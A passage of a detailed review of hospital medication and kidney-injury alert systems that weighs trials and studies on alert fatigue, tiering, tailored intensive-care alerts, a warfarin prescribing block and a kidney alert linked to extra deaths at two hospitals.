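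These figures don't show whether the overrides were wrong, and Wright and colleagues did not count monitoring the patient as acceptance. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, an earlier study, covered primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of overrides appropriate, even though the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. Overriding most alerts is harder to defend when they concern drug pairs that an expert panel had decided patients should never take together.

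### Timing, batching and one-click dismissal

The old system showed an interaction alert as soon as the clinician selected a drug, but the new one showed it only when the clinician signed the order. By then the clinician had filled in the rest of the order, and Wright and colleagues suggest that this work may leave people more committed to the drug. To heed the alert at that point, the clinician has to discard finished work instead of just making a different choice.

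Waiting until signing also caused alerts to arrive in batches, because clinicians can sign several orders together and the software checks all the drug pairs at once. If a clinician signs four new orders for a patient who already takes six drugs, the software checks 24 pairs of a new drug with a current one and six pairs of new drugs, 30 in all. A serious alert can easily appear among minor ones. In one example from the Brigham, a middle-tier alert about warfarin and ciprofloxacin shared the screen with two bottom-tier alerts.

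Clinicians could then dismiss the whole batch with one click. The old system had required a separate response to each pair and a reason for each middle-tier override. The new software could also have required a reason, but the hospital made it optional.

One-click dismissal also makes the acceptance rate harder to interpret. When a clinician glances at a batch of five alerts and dismisses them with one click, that single decision counts as five overrides in the records. Part of the fall in acceptance may therefore come from larger batches rather than from clinicians deciding to ignore alerts more often.

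Wright and colleagues think the weaker tiering probably did more damage than the other changes. They rely on figures from Paterno and colleagues, which they describe as the result of adding tiers to an existing system. That overstates the evidence, because Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals and did not follow either through a change. Wright and colleagues did not test the new features separately, and they say a randomized trial would be the best way to do so.

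A systematic review of 39 studies, *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019), casts some doubt on tiering. The review excluded hard stops because they restrict what clinicians can do. Among the remaining designs, tiering did not clearly raise acceptance of alerts. Only matching alerts to professional roles appeared to help, for example by sending some to pharmacists, who could filter out irrelevant advice before contacting the prescriber.

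The review's definition of tiering was broad, however, and covered any alert that indicated the level of risk, even in systems that used interruptive pop-ups for every level. By that definition the Brigham's new software was tiered too. The review is a reason to doubt that coloured labels are enough, but it is less informative about the older Boston design, in which most alerts did not interrupt clinicians.

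The review also compared results across hospitals that measured acceptance differently. Some researchers count only the clinician's click in the alert, while others also search the chart for later changes to the order. In three studies that used both methods, searching the chart gave acceptance rates about twice as high. Wright and colleagues counted only clicks, so they would have missed any dose a clinician went back to change after dismissing a batch of alerts.

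### Did fewer alerts restore attention?

A committee at Partners suspected that clinicians were ignoring serious alerts because they saw so many minor ones. On March 1, 2016, the hospital stopped showing bottom-tier alerts unless a clinician asked to see them. Wright and colleagues treated this change as a natural experiment and compared the six months before it with the six months after.

The number of interruptive interaction alerts fell by 50.5%. Acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for top-tier alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for middle-tier alerts. The starting figures differ slightly from those above because they cover different months. Both increases were statistically significant. Each compares alerts within the same tier, so the increases do not simply reflect the removal of the least important alerts.

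But the increases were small. Middle-tier acceptance had been 29.3% in the old system, so halving the interaction alerts recovered only about a tenth of the loss. Renewed attention may not explain all of even that gain, because removing bottom-tier alerts also made the batches smaller.

The experiment was a weaker test of alert fatigue than it first appears, because clinicians still received alerts about allergies, doses and duplicate drugs. Total alerts fell by only a fifth, from about 35 per 100 orders to about 28, which was still about three times the rate in the old system. A much larger cut might have had a larger effect.

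Lost trust is another possible explanation. Wright and colleagues point out that once clinicians have learned to disregard alerts, reducing the number may not change their minds. Six months may also be too short for them to notice that the remaining alerts are more useful. However, the hospital's records showed no upward trend in acceptance two years after the switch, so the problem seemed unlikely to solve itself.

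### A similar cut in Baltimore

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, turned off alerts for drug interactions that a commercial database rated "intermediate" and kept only those for interactions rated "severe". *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight et al., 2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after.

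The share of medication orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that clinicians cancelled in response rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. To see which alerts had become more effective, Knight and colleagues looked at orders that triggered only one alert.

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 7.7% | 7.7% |
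| Drug allergy | 21.4% | 17.9% |

Acceptance did not rise for either duplicate-drug or allergy alerts, as it should have if clinicians had been ignoring useful alerts because there were too many. The result for duplicate drugs is fairly precise, since the 95% confidence interval for the relative change ran from a 6.5% decrease to a 7.4% increase.

Clinicians accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts (2.1%) before the change and 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) after it. The acceptance rate nearly doubled, but clinicians may not have changed their behaviour. The hospital's records from before the change did not separate severe alerts from intermediate ones. If 4,461 of the earlier alerts were also severe, and clinicians accepted 175 of those, then they accepted 223 of the other 14,756, or 1.5%. In that case, the acceptance rate for severe alerts was 3.9% in both periods, and the average rose only because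 the hospital removed the alerts that clinicians accepted least.

The Boston experiment avoids this problem by comparing acceptance within each tier, so it is better evidence that reducing alerts has a real but small effect. The Baltimore findings are a reason to doubt that the benefit extends to other types of alert.

The Baltimore software shared some weaknesses with the Brigham's new system. Alerts appeared when clinicians signed their orders, and several alerts about the same drug appeared together in identical type. An interaction alert named only the categories of the two drugs, so clinicians had to open another screen to learn which drugs were involved and how serious the interaction was. The hospital removed many alerts but did not make the remaining ones easier to understand.

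It also left a large source of unhelpful alerts in place. The software warned about duplicates even for drugs that clinicians commonly order more than once a day. After the change, duplicate-drug alerts made up 77% of the single alerts. Any clinicians who distrusted the system because its alerts were usually irrelevant still had good reason to.

Reducing alerts can be worthwhile even if clinicians pay no more attention to those that remain. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) reports that staff at one hospital spent 65 hours a month on alerts, down from 143, with no evidence that they were slower to seek help for deteriorating patients. Northern Light Health's *Reducing Medication Errors by Revamping mCDS Alerting* (2023) reports fewer medication errors after the health system cut clinically irrelevant interaction alerts by 72%. But the health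 system also added alerts for previously unmonitored drugs in the same project, and these may explain the improvement.

### Why hospitals keep so many alerts

Vendors of drug interaction lists rate how dangerous a pair of drugs is in general because they lack clinical information about individual patients, according to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*. A combination that is risky for someone with failing kidneys may therefore trigger the same alert for someone with healthy kidneys.

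Rating an alert as severe does not solve this, because the rating describes how bad the harm could be, not how likely it is for the patient. At a large teaching hospital studied in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two types of blood thinner caused about half of the alerts. Many false positives arose because the software ignored patients' test results or looked for overlapping drugs over too long a period. Choosing alerts to suit a particular setting, as Dutch intensive care units have done, addresses this problem more directly than keeping the alerts a vendor rates as severe.

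The databases also differ from one another. Paterno looked up the muscle relaxant cyclobenzaprine with the painkiller tramadol in two standard references. One listed no interaction, and the other listed a "major" one because of a possible risk of seizures. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, a comparison of three databases, recommends a universal framework for rating severity and evidence. Without such a framework, a cautious vendor can include any pair that someone considers dangerous.

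Vendors also have a legal motive to do so. *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (Ridgely and Greenberg, 2012) explains that vendors' lawyers warn of lawsuits over missing interactions. A patient injured by an interaction can point to the alert that the software failed to show, but it is much harder to trace an injury to the hundreds of needless alerts that led a doctor to stop reading them. Vendors therefore produce lists with far too many interactions, and some of their contracts forbid hospitals to change the severity levels. Other contract terms shift the legal risk of any modification to the hospital.

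The fear of lawsuits seems out of proportion to their number. Ridgely and Greenberg searched databases of US jury verdicts and settlements and found that well under 1% of malpractice cases involved drug interactions. They could not tell how complete the databases were, and rare lawsuits can still be expensive. In 2019, Knight and colleagues knew of no lawsuit against a hospital for turning off medication alerts.

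Excess alerts may increase the legal risk to clinicians. The software records every alert that a doctor dismisses, and a patient's lawyer could use that record as evidence of negligence. Ridgely and Greenberg found two cases in which courts faulted physicians for not considering warnings in a printed drug reference. They argue that a court would be even more likely to fault a doctor who had seen the warning on a screen while prescribing.

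Ridgely and Greenberg's preferred remedy is a shorter list of clinically significant interactions, backed by national experts. Courts would probably accept such a list as evidence of good practice, which would partly protect vendors and doctors who relied on it. The two worked at the RAND Corporation, which the US government had asked to develop such a list with Partners, so they were not neutral about the idea. The alternative is for each hospital to review its own alerts, but Knight and colleagues warn that this takes many hours of work by people from several professions, and that smaller hospitals may not manage it.

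## Alerts limited to high-risk drug combinations in Dutch intensive care

Severity tiers like those in Boston rank drug interactions by how much harm they could do. A Dutch research team instead asked which interactions matter in intensive care, and switched off the alerts for most of the others. It tested the change in a randomized trial in nine intensive care units. The main measure was the number of high-risk drug combinations that patients received, which is a better guide to safety than how often doctors accepted an alert.

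### Why intensive care needs its own list

Intensive care patients are unusually vulnerable to drug interactions, because they take many drugs at once and their kidneys and livers often clear drugs poorly. But staff monitor them continuously and can often detect and treat a harmful effect early. Beta blockers, for example, can hide the warning signs of low blood sugar in a patient who takes insulin. That can be dangerous at home, but less so in intensive care, where nurses routinely measure blood sugar. Some patients also need a risky combination because going without either drug would be worse.

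Dutch hospitals take their interaction alerts from a national database that pharmacists first developed for use outside hospitals. In the trial protocol, *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (2019), Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues argue that such a database produces too many irrelevant alerts in intensive care and leads doctors to override the relevant ones as well. Earlier research supports their first claim. Intensive care clinicians override about 90% of interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate, according to Bellmann and Weiler's German-language review, *Arzneimittelinteraktionen bei kritisch Kranken* (2024).

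### How experts sorted the interactions

*Improving medication safety in the Intensive Care by identifying relevant drug-drug interactions* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team decided which alerts to keep. They used a Delphi procedure, in which experts rate each item separately, discuss the ones they disagree on, and rate those again. They invited 30 experts, nearly all intensive care doctors or hospital pharmacists, and at least 26 answered each questionnaire.

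The researchers first searched seven years of records from six units and found 216 types of interaction. A type usually covers whole classes of drugs, such as anti-inflammatory painkillers with corticosteroids. The experts rated 73 types that had occurred at least 100 times and 75 rarer ones that the national database linked to severe, life-threatening or fatal consequences.

The experts scored each interaction from 1 (negligible effects) to 5 (a combination to avoid). A score of 2 meant that routine monitoring would catch any harm in time, and a score of 3 meant that doctors would need to order extra monitoring or change how they gave the drugs. An interaction counted as relevant if its most common score was 3 or higher. The excluded interactions therefore included some that the experts thought could cause harm but expected the unit's normal checks to deal with.

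| Group of interactions | Relevant | Not relevant | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (73 types) | 25 | 43 | 5 |
| Rarer but severe (75 types) | 61 | 10 | 4 |

The panel excluded every interaction for which the advice in the database is to monitor glucose, potassium or sodium, and kept only 2 of the 16 for which the advice is to test blood clotting. It kept all 37 for which the advice is to measure a drug's level in the blood, which units do not do routinely for every drug.

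Most of the excluded interactions were common, so the list could remove a large share of alerts. In *Clinically relevant potential drug-drug interactions in intensive care patients*, Bakker, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2021) looked for interactions in 103,871 admissions to 13 Dutch units. They found an average of 70.1 per 1,000 drug administrations, but only 31.0 when they counted just the relevant types. The 53 types that the panel had judged irrelevant made up 49% of all interactions.

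An interaction that is unimportant in intensive care can become important when the patient leaves. In the same study, 42.7% of patients had at least one potential interaction at discharge. Many of these interactions could disturb blood pressure, potassium or blood sugar, which a general ward checks less often. Bakker and colleagues suggest showing alerts for such interactions at discharge, when the doctors taking over could arrange checks.

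The list also depends on expert opinion, since no objective standard exists for which interactions are relevant. Doctors' and pharmacists' ratings did not differ, which is somewhat reassuring, but all the experts worked in the Netherlands, and other specialists might disagree.

### The trial and its results

In a stepped-wedge trial, every unit starts in the control group, and the units switch to the new system at different times, in random order. Researchers then compare patients treated before and after the switch. In this trial, one unit was due to switch each month for nine months. The team chose this design because they thought it would be unethical to take all alerts away from doctors who already used them.

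The trial included 9,887 patients between September 2018 and September 2019, with 4,353 in the control group and 5,534 in the intervention group. Control patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, and intervention patients received 26.2, or 26% fewer. After the team adjusted for the grouping of patients within units and for prognostic factors, the difference was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

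The trial's design can produce a gap like this between the raw and adjusted results. Units that switch early contribute mostly intervention patients, while those that switch late contribute mostly control patients. If the early units already used fewer risky combinations, the intervention group will look better even if the alerts have no effect.

Suppose two units treat the same number of patients. Unit A switches early, so 70% of its patients are in the intervention group, and Unit B switches late, so 30% are. Before the switch, Unit A has 25 high-risk combinations per 1,000 administrations and Unit B has 40. The new alerts cut both rates by 12%, to 22 and 35.2.

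- Control average: (0.3 × 25) + (0.7 × 40) = 35.5
- Intervention average: (0.7 × 22) + (0.3 × 35.2) = 26.0

The raw fall is 27%, although the alerts reduced the rate in each unit by only 12%. These rates are invented, but they show that a moderate imbalance could account for the whole gap in the Dutch trial. Differences between patients could also have contributed. With only nine units, random ordering cannot ensure the two groups are alike, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate.

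Intervention patients were treated later on average, so any general improvement in prescribing during the year would make the new alerts look more effective than they were. The protocol allowed the researchers to adjust for time trends if necessary, but Bakker and colleagues expected little risk of this bias over ten months.

The team had planned the trial around a 20% reduction, which a senior intensive care doctor on the team considered clinically relevant, but even the upper end of the confidence interval falls short of that. In the earlier study of 13 units, patients had about one relevant interaction per admission. At that rate, a 12% reduction would prevent about one high-risk combination for every eight patients.

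Bellmann and Weiler also report that doctors appropriately monitored more of the high-risk combinations that patients received, and that patients spent less time in intensive care. The protocol counted a combination as appropriately handled if the records showed a recommended step, such as a heart tracing (ECG), a blood test or a change of dose. This outcome therefore includes responses that acceptance rates often miss, such as overriding an alert and then ordering an ECG.

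The shorter stays are harder to attribute to the alerts. Avoiding one high-risk combination for every eight patients would noticeably shorten the average stay only if those combinations often delayed recovery.

The main result also concerns exposure to risky combinations, not injuries. *Adverse drug events caused by three high-risk drug–drug interactions* (2023), a study of intensive care patients, found that some of these combinations caused severe and highly preventable injuries. But injuries may not fall in proportion to exposure, because doctors may avoid the combinations that were least likely to cause harm.

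This uncertainty matters most for drugs that prolong the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an ECG. Prolongation can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, and pairs of these drugs made up 72% of the relevant interactions in the 13 units. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool*, an observational study across a health system, examined alerts intended to prevent drug-induced QT prolongation, which occurred in 16.7% of cases with an alert and 8.5% of those without one. The alerts therefore picked out patients at higher risk, but the researchers found no evidence that they reduced that risk.

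### Selecting alerts or adding them?

The trial combined two different changes. Five of the nine units had already used interaction alerts for four to six years, and their intervention was to switch off the alerts that the panel considered irrelevant. Their duplicate-drug alerts stayed on, as did alerts for any interactions the panel had not assessed. The other four units had no interaction alerts before the trial, and their intervention was to introduce only the relevant ones.

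Only data from the five units that already had alerts can show whether doctors respond better when hospitals remove irrelevant ones. The 12% estimate covers all nine units, so it does not isolate that effect. An overall fall of 12% could also come from a 27% fall in the four newly equipped units and no change in the other five, if each unit counted equally. A 27% fall is plausible, because Bakker and colleagues cite a review in which technology-based measures improved interaction outcomes by 15% to 29%.

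Some evidence suggests that merely adding alerts does little. Seven of the 13 units in the earlier study introduced standard interaction alerts during data collection, and Bakker and colleagues saw no qualitative change in the interactions afterwards. If standard alerts have almost no effect in Dutch intensive care, any success in the four newly equipped units was probably partly due to the choice of alerts. But Bakker and colleagues mention the lack of change only briefly, without figures, and the study was not designed to measure the effect of alerts.

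Researchers also trained doctors at each unit in the new system. Before the switch, every unit received two reports comparing its drug interactions with those of the other units. Some of the improvement may have come from this attention rather than from the change in alerts, especially since the doctors knew when their unit had switched.

The trial is good evidence that a short list of alerts chosen for a unit's patients, along with training, works better than what these units had before. It is weaker evidence that removing alerts makes doctors heed the ones that remain. Another trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning units to no interaction alerts, the standard list or the tailored list.

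Its main outcome also could not show whether switching off the other alerts was safe, because it counted only the combinations on the panel's list. An increase in the excluded combinations would not have affected it.

### Using the patient's own history

A list for intensive care still triggers the same alerts for every patient there. Bakker and colleagues suggest tailoring alerts for the most common interactions to the individual patient. For instance, alerts about QT-prolonging drugs could take account of age, heart disease and potassium level, and alerts about combining painkillers with corticosteroids could appear only for patients with other risk factors.

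Patient data is simpler to use for allergy alerts, because a patient who has already taken a drug safely is less likely to react to it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* tested how many alerts this reasoning might remove, using a year of allergy alerts from the 1,306-bed University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. In 2023, prescribers there received 101,492 allergy alerts and overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest concerned related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine.

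For each alert, the researchers checked whether the hospital had given the patient the same drug before. It had in 70% of cases, and in 52% it had given the drug after staff recorded the allergy. The researchers concluded that hospitals might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of allergy alerts.

The upper figure is hard to justify because it also counts patients who had received the drug only before the allergy appeared in their record. They may have become allergic since, or the earlier dose may have caused the recorded reaction.

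The lower figure is more convincing, but the researchers assumed, without confirming it, that patients had tolerated the earlier doses. Some patients may have had a delayed or unrecorded reaction. Others may have received the drug through desensitization, in which doctors give small, increasing doses under supervision. A few drugs, including the antibiotic vancomycin, can also cause a reaction in someone who has tolerated them before.

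Prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. The researchers suspect that most prescribers knew about the earlier doses, but they acknowledge that prescribers may override alerts out of habit. The nearly identical rates don't prove either explanation, but they fit habit better, because prescribers who considered past tolerance should have been more careful with patients who had no record of earlier doses.

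Suppression would also remove most of the few alerts that prescribers accepted. They accepted 1,074 alerts that year, 718 of them for patients who had received the drug before. Nobody checked whether accepting these alerts prevented reactions or needlessly denied patients a suitable drug, and a hospital would need to find out before it switched off the whole group.

The researchers propose that the software keep interrupting prescribers for drugs such as vancomycin, for which past tolerance is a poor guide. For other drugs, they propose replacing the interruption with a passive alert that shows the patient's earlier doses, so a prescriber with doubts could still investigate. Commercial record systems make this difficult because their allergy filters typically use only the type and severity of the recorded reaction.

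A patient's past tolerance of a drug also becomes less informative with time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* looked at alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers that drew on patients' genetic test results. Unlike the Birmingham prescribers, these clinicians responded quite differently when a patient had used the drug before. They were more likely to accept an alert when more time had passed since the last prescription, particularly after about 409 days. The researchers suggest letting clinicians "snooze" an alert for a year. But a patient whose kidneys begin to fail during that year may no longer be able to take the same painkiller safely.

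Neither of these studies suppressed alerts and then followed what happened to patients. The Dutch trial did switch alerts off, but according to a fixed list rather than each patient's history.

Machine learning could combine many more details about a patient than a simple rule can. But the Birmingham researchers warn that existing filters often learn from clinicians' past responses and may repeat the clinicians' mistakes. At their hospital, a model that predicted an override every time would have been right for 98.9% of allergy alerts. A filter based on its predictions would have suppressed every allergy alert, including any that pointed to a real allergy. A safer filter would need to learn from what happened to patients after they took the drug.

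## Two hospital trials with unintended effects: a prescribing block and a kidney warning

The Dutch trial's main outcome could not reveal harm from the alerts themselves, but two American trials found signs of it. In Philadelphia, a block on prescribing two drugs that are dangerous together sharply changed prescribing but delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. In Connecticut and Rhode Island, an alert about kidney injury made no overall difference to patients, but at two of the six hospitals more patients died in the group with alerts.

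### A near hard stop in Philadelphia

The dose of warfarin that prevents clots is close to the dose that causes bleeding. *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin*, a Swedish study, gives this as the reason the drug often causes serious bleeding in the gut or brain. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, so a dose that was safe can become too strong. Brian Strom, who led the Philadelphia trial, told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that this interaction was one of the "very, very few" of proven importance.

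Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered both warfarin and the antibiotic, but some prescribed them together anyway. Strom and Schinnar's team built a stronger alert, described in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011). It blocked the order and stated that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic had to stop the antibiotic first. A clinician ordering the antibiotic had to phone the hospital pharmacy, which would explain how to place the order.

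Prescribers could get past the block without a phone call only by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly affects people with weak immune systems. Because of these exceptions, the team called the alert a "nearly hard stop".

The team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to the block or to the existing system of pharmacists' calls. In the control group, the software recorded when the block would have appeared but did not show it. Clinicians gave the desired response if they did not order the drug again within 10 minutes.

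| | Near hard stop | Pharmacists' calls only |
|---|---|---|
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Clinicians who triggered an alert | 55 | 45 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The block roughly halved reordering, from 86.5% of alerts to 42.8%. The adjusted odds of reordering fell by 88% (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33), which Strom and Schinnar describe as clinicians being 88% less likely to reorder. Odds change more than percentages do when an outcome is common.

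The ten-minute limit leaves out what happened later. A case would have counted as a success even if the clinician reordered the drug that evening, and a pharmacist's call that changed a control patient's treatment after half an hour might not have counted.

The block worked best in its first three months and became steadily less effective after that, though the two groups still differed at the end. The reason for the decline is unclear. Clinicians who encountered the block saw it only three or four times each on average, which seems too few to cause fatigue.

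### What four delays can show

The university's ethics board at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the block from the control group, because the block seemed certain to work. It eventually approved the trial with monthly checks for harm.

Those checks found four patients whose treatment the block had disrupted. One received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it when needed to prevent an infection. The other two received warfarin late, by one day and three days. The team found no infection or blood clot in the patients' records that the delays could have caused. The board still considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial, just over six months into a planned seven.

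The four cases are good evidence that the block could keep needed drugs from patients despite its exceptions, because the team looked for problems that were likely or definitely related to it. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because with only 52 patients the observed rate of 7.7% is imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Strom and Schinnar also describe delays only in the intervention group, so there is no rate for ordinary care to compare with.

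The four delays also can't show that the block did more harm than good, because nobody counted the bleeds it prevented. The two groups' responses to alerts differed by 44 percentage points. If the same difference held for patients, the block kept about 23 of the 52 patients from getting both drugs. Suppose that one in 20 patients who take both has a serious bleed as a result. The block would then have prevented about one such bleed, which many doctors would consider worth four delays that caused no apparent injury. If the rate were one in 200, the delays would look much worse. Both rates are invented. Even a careful count of bleeds would probably not have settled the question, because the trial had only 96 patients.

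Harm from a block is easier to see than its benefit, because a patient's chart records a late dose but not a bleed that the block prevented. The ethics board's decision was still reasonable, because the block had a known harm and an unknown benefit, and pharmacists could keep phoning clinicians.

### Asking only for a reason

The same team tested a milder alert for combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. These painkillers hinder clotting, damage the stomach lining and make patients more sensitive to warfarin. The team randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a commercial passive alert or a customized one that required a response (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*). To override the customized alert, clinicians had to pause and enter a specific reason, according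 to the trial's registration (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*).

Requiring clinicians to give a reason made no detectable difference. They gave the desired response to 25% of the alerts that required one (114 of 464) and to 28% of the passive alerts (154 of 560). The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16), so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit or a substantial harm. It still weakens the general case for interrupting clinicians, which rests largely on trials that did not compare an interruption directly with a passive alert.

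Comparing the two Philadelphia trials suggests that the block worked because it was hard to get past, and that interrupting clinicians alone was not enough. But no one randomly assigned clinicians to one alert or the other. The trials also involved different drugs, and the control group saw a passive alert in the painkiller trial but no alert on the screen in the antibiotic trial.

### Making exceptions fast enough

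A hospital that wants to block a dangerous order therefore has to decide how hard the block should be to override. If clinicians can get past it by typing any reason, it may work no better than the painkiller alert. If they have to make a phone call, some will put it off, and patients with a good reason to take both drugs will wait. Penn Medicine reported in 2010 that about 300 patients a year received both warfarin and the antibiotic, which was sometimes justified, for instance in people with HIV.

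The *Pneumocystis* option was a quick exception for one specific, legitimate reason. Clinicians used it for only seven of the 194 alerts, so they do not seem to have treated it as a loophole. A hospital could list other accepted reasons in the same way and require a phone call only for reasons not on the list.

The wording of the alert may also have caused delays. The text, as Strom and Schinnar quote it, did not mention the *Pneumocystis* option. It also had no instructions for clinicians ordering warfarin for a patient who needed to stay on the antibiotic, although they could have called the pharmacist. Two of the four delays involved warfarin. Nobody has shown that the wording caused them, but clearer instructions would have been easy to add.

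After the trial, the hospitals went back to having pharmacists phone the clinicians, which makes someone other than a busy prescriber responsible for following up. A block could do the same by notifying a pharmacist as soon as it appears, so that an unresolved order does not sit for three days. When an AI system refuses a request, no one is notified to follow up unless its developer arranges it.

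Blocks may also work better when they are rare. One study in the Yale review of hard stops, as reported by TechTarget, linked less frequent blocks to greater acceptance by clinicians. The reviewers advise hospitals to involve users in the design and to look carefully for harm. Delayed treatment is only one possible harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes a rise in surgical infections after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery.

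### A kidney alert at six hospitals

The second trial tested an alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. The alert did not block any action. Acute kidney injury affects about 15% of hospital patients and is associated with a nearly tenfold higher risk of dying in hospital. But it causes no symptoms, and clinicians record fewer than half of cases. Many hospitals introduced alerts on the assumption that earlier recognition would improve care.

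*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption on 6,030 adults at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. Software looked for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. If a patient's creatinine rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its lowest level in the previous week, the software randomly assigned the patient to alerts or usual care.

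For patients in the alert group, a message popped up when anyone who could write orders opened the record. Clinicians could use it to add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list, and it linked to a set of low-risk tests, but it did not recommend a treatment. Agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis silenced the alert for that clinician for 48 hours. For patients in the usual care group, the software logged the alerts without showing them to clinicians.

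The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3% of patients with alerts (653 of 3,059) and 20.9% of those without (622 of 2,971), a relative risk of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Wilson and colleagues had hoped for a 20% reduction, which they thought would justify another interruption. The confidence interval makes a reduction of more than about 7% unlikely.

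Clinicians noticed the alerts. They recorded the diagnosis for 70.0% of patients in the alert group, compared with 63.0% in the usual care group, and ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4%, compared with 34.8%. They consulted kidney specialists equally often in both groups.

False alarms cannot explain the lack of benefit. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients were wrongly identified as having kidney injury, because of laboratory errors. By the trial's definition, the positive predictive value was therefore about 99.8%, compared with 8.3% in the first worked example of a drug alert.

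### More deaths at two hospitals

Two of the six hospitals were non-teaching, and patients with alerts did worse there than patients without them. Subtracting the deaths at those two hospitals from the totals gives the figures for the four teaching hospitals.

| Hospitals | Deaths within 14 days, alerts | Deaths within 14 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
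| Four teaching | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

The relative risk of death with alerts was 1.82 at the two non-teaching hospitals (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72) and 0.89 at the four teaching hospitals (0.74 to 1.06). Overall death rates were equal with and without alerts, so a higher rate with alerts in one group of hospitals had to come with a lower rate in the other. If we conclude from these figures that alerts caused deaths at the non-teaching hospitals, we also have to consider whether they prevented deaths at the teaching hospitals.

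Wilson and colleagues planned to compare the hospitals, and added a formal test for differences between them before the alerts began at the two where harm later appeared. But they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, which gives many chances to find a pattern by accident. The team did not adjust the confidence intervals for multiple comparisons. Some of the gap also seems to reflect differences between the patients, because adjusting for their condition at the start reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31).

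Other evidence makes chance a less convincing explanation. The P value for the difference in deaths was 0.003. The death rate at the non-teaching hospitals two years before the trial was also 8.6%, so the usual care group does not seem to have had unusually few deaths. In an earlier trial of kidney alerts that Wilson led in Philadelphia, 7.7% of patients with alerts died, compared with 7.1% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review of kidney alerts written for children's specialists, the alerts in that trial improved neither care nor outcomes.

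Wilson and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating" and say it is too early to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status. They also write that the assumption of minimal risk, which had allowed the trial to run without patients' consent, "proved incorrect". Their more cautious description of the finding fits the evidence better than this firmer conclusion.

The team tested each possible cause by checking whether the extra risk shrank after adjusting for it. Too much intravenous fluid was an obvious candidate, since it can overload the heart and lungs. Wilson's (2025) slides for a talk, *A Trial of a "Kidney Action Team" for Hospitalized Patients*, show that adjusting for fluids changed the relative risk only from 1.58 to 1.59. Adjusting for the number of other alerts left it at 1.58, which counts against alert fatigue as the cause. But only 92 patients died at the two hospitals,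 so the analysis could have missed a modest contribution from any of these factors.

Three other explanations remain untested. The alerts may have distracted clinicians from more important care. Larger teaching hospitals may have had safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that caught mistakes the alerts caused. Clinicians may have felt pressure to intervene when the patient didn't need it, perhaps for fear of a lawsuit. Wilson told Medical Xpress that the team had no "one clear culprit" (*Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks*, 2021).

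The trial's safety board reviewed the data four times, but it pooled all the hospitals in its analyses. It could easily have missed harm at two small hospitals with 13% of the patients.

### Adding specific advice

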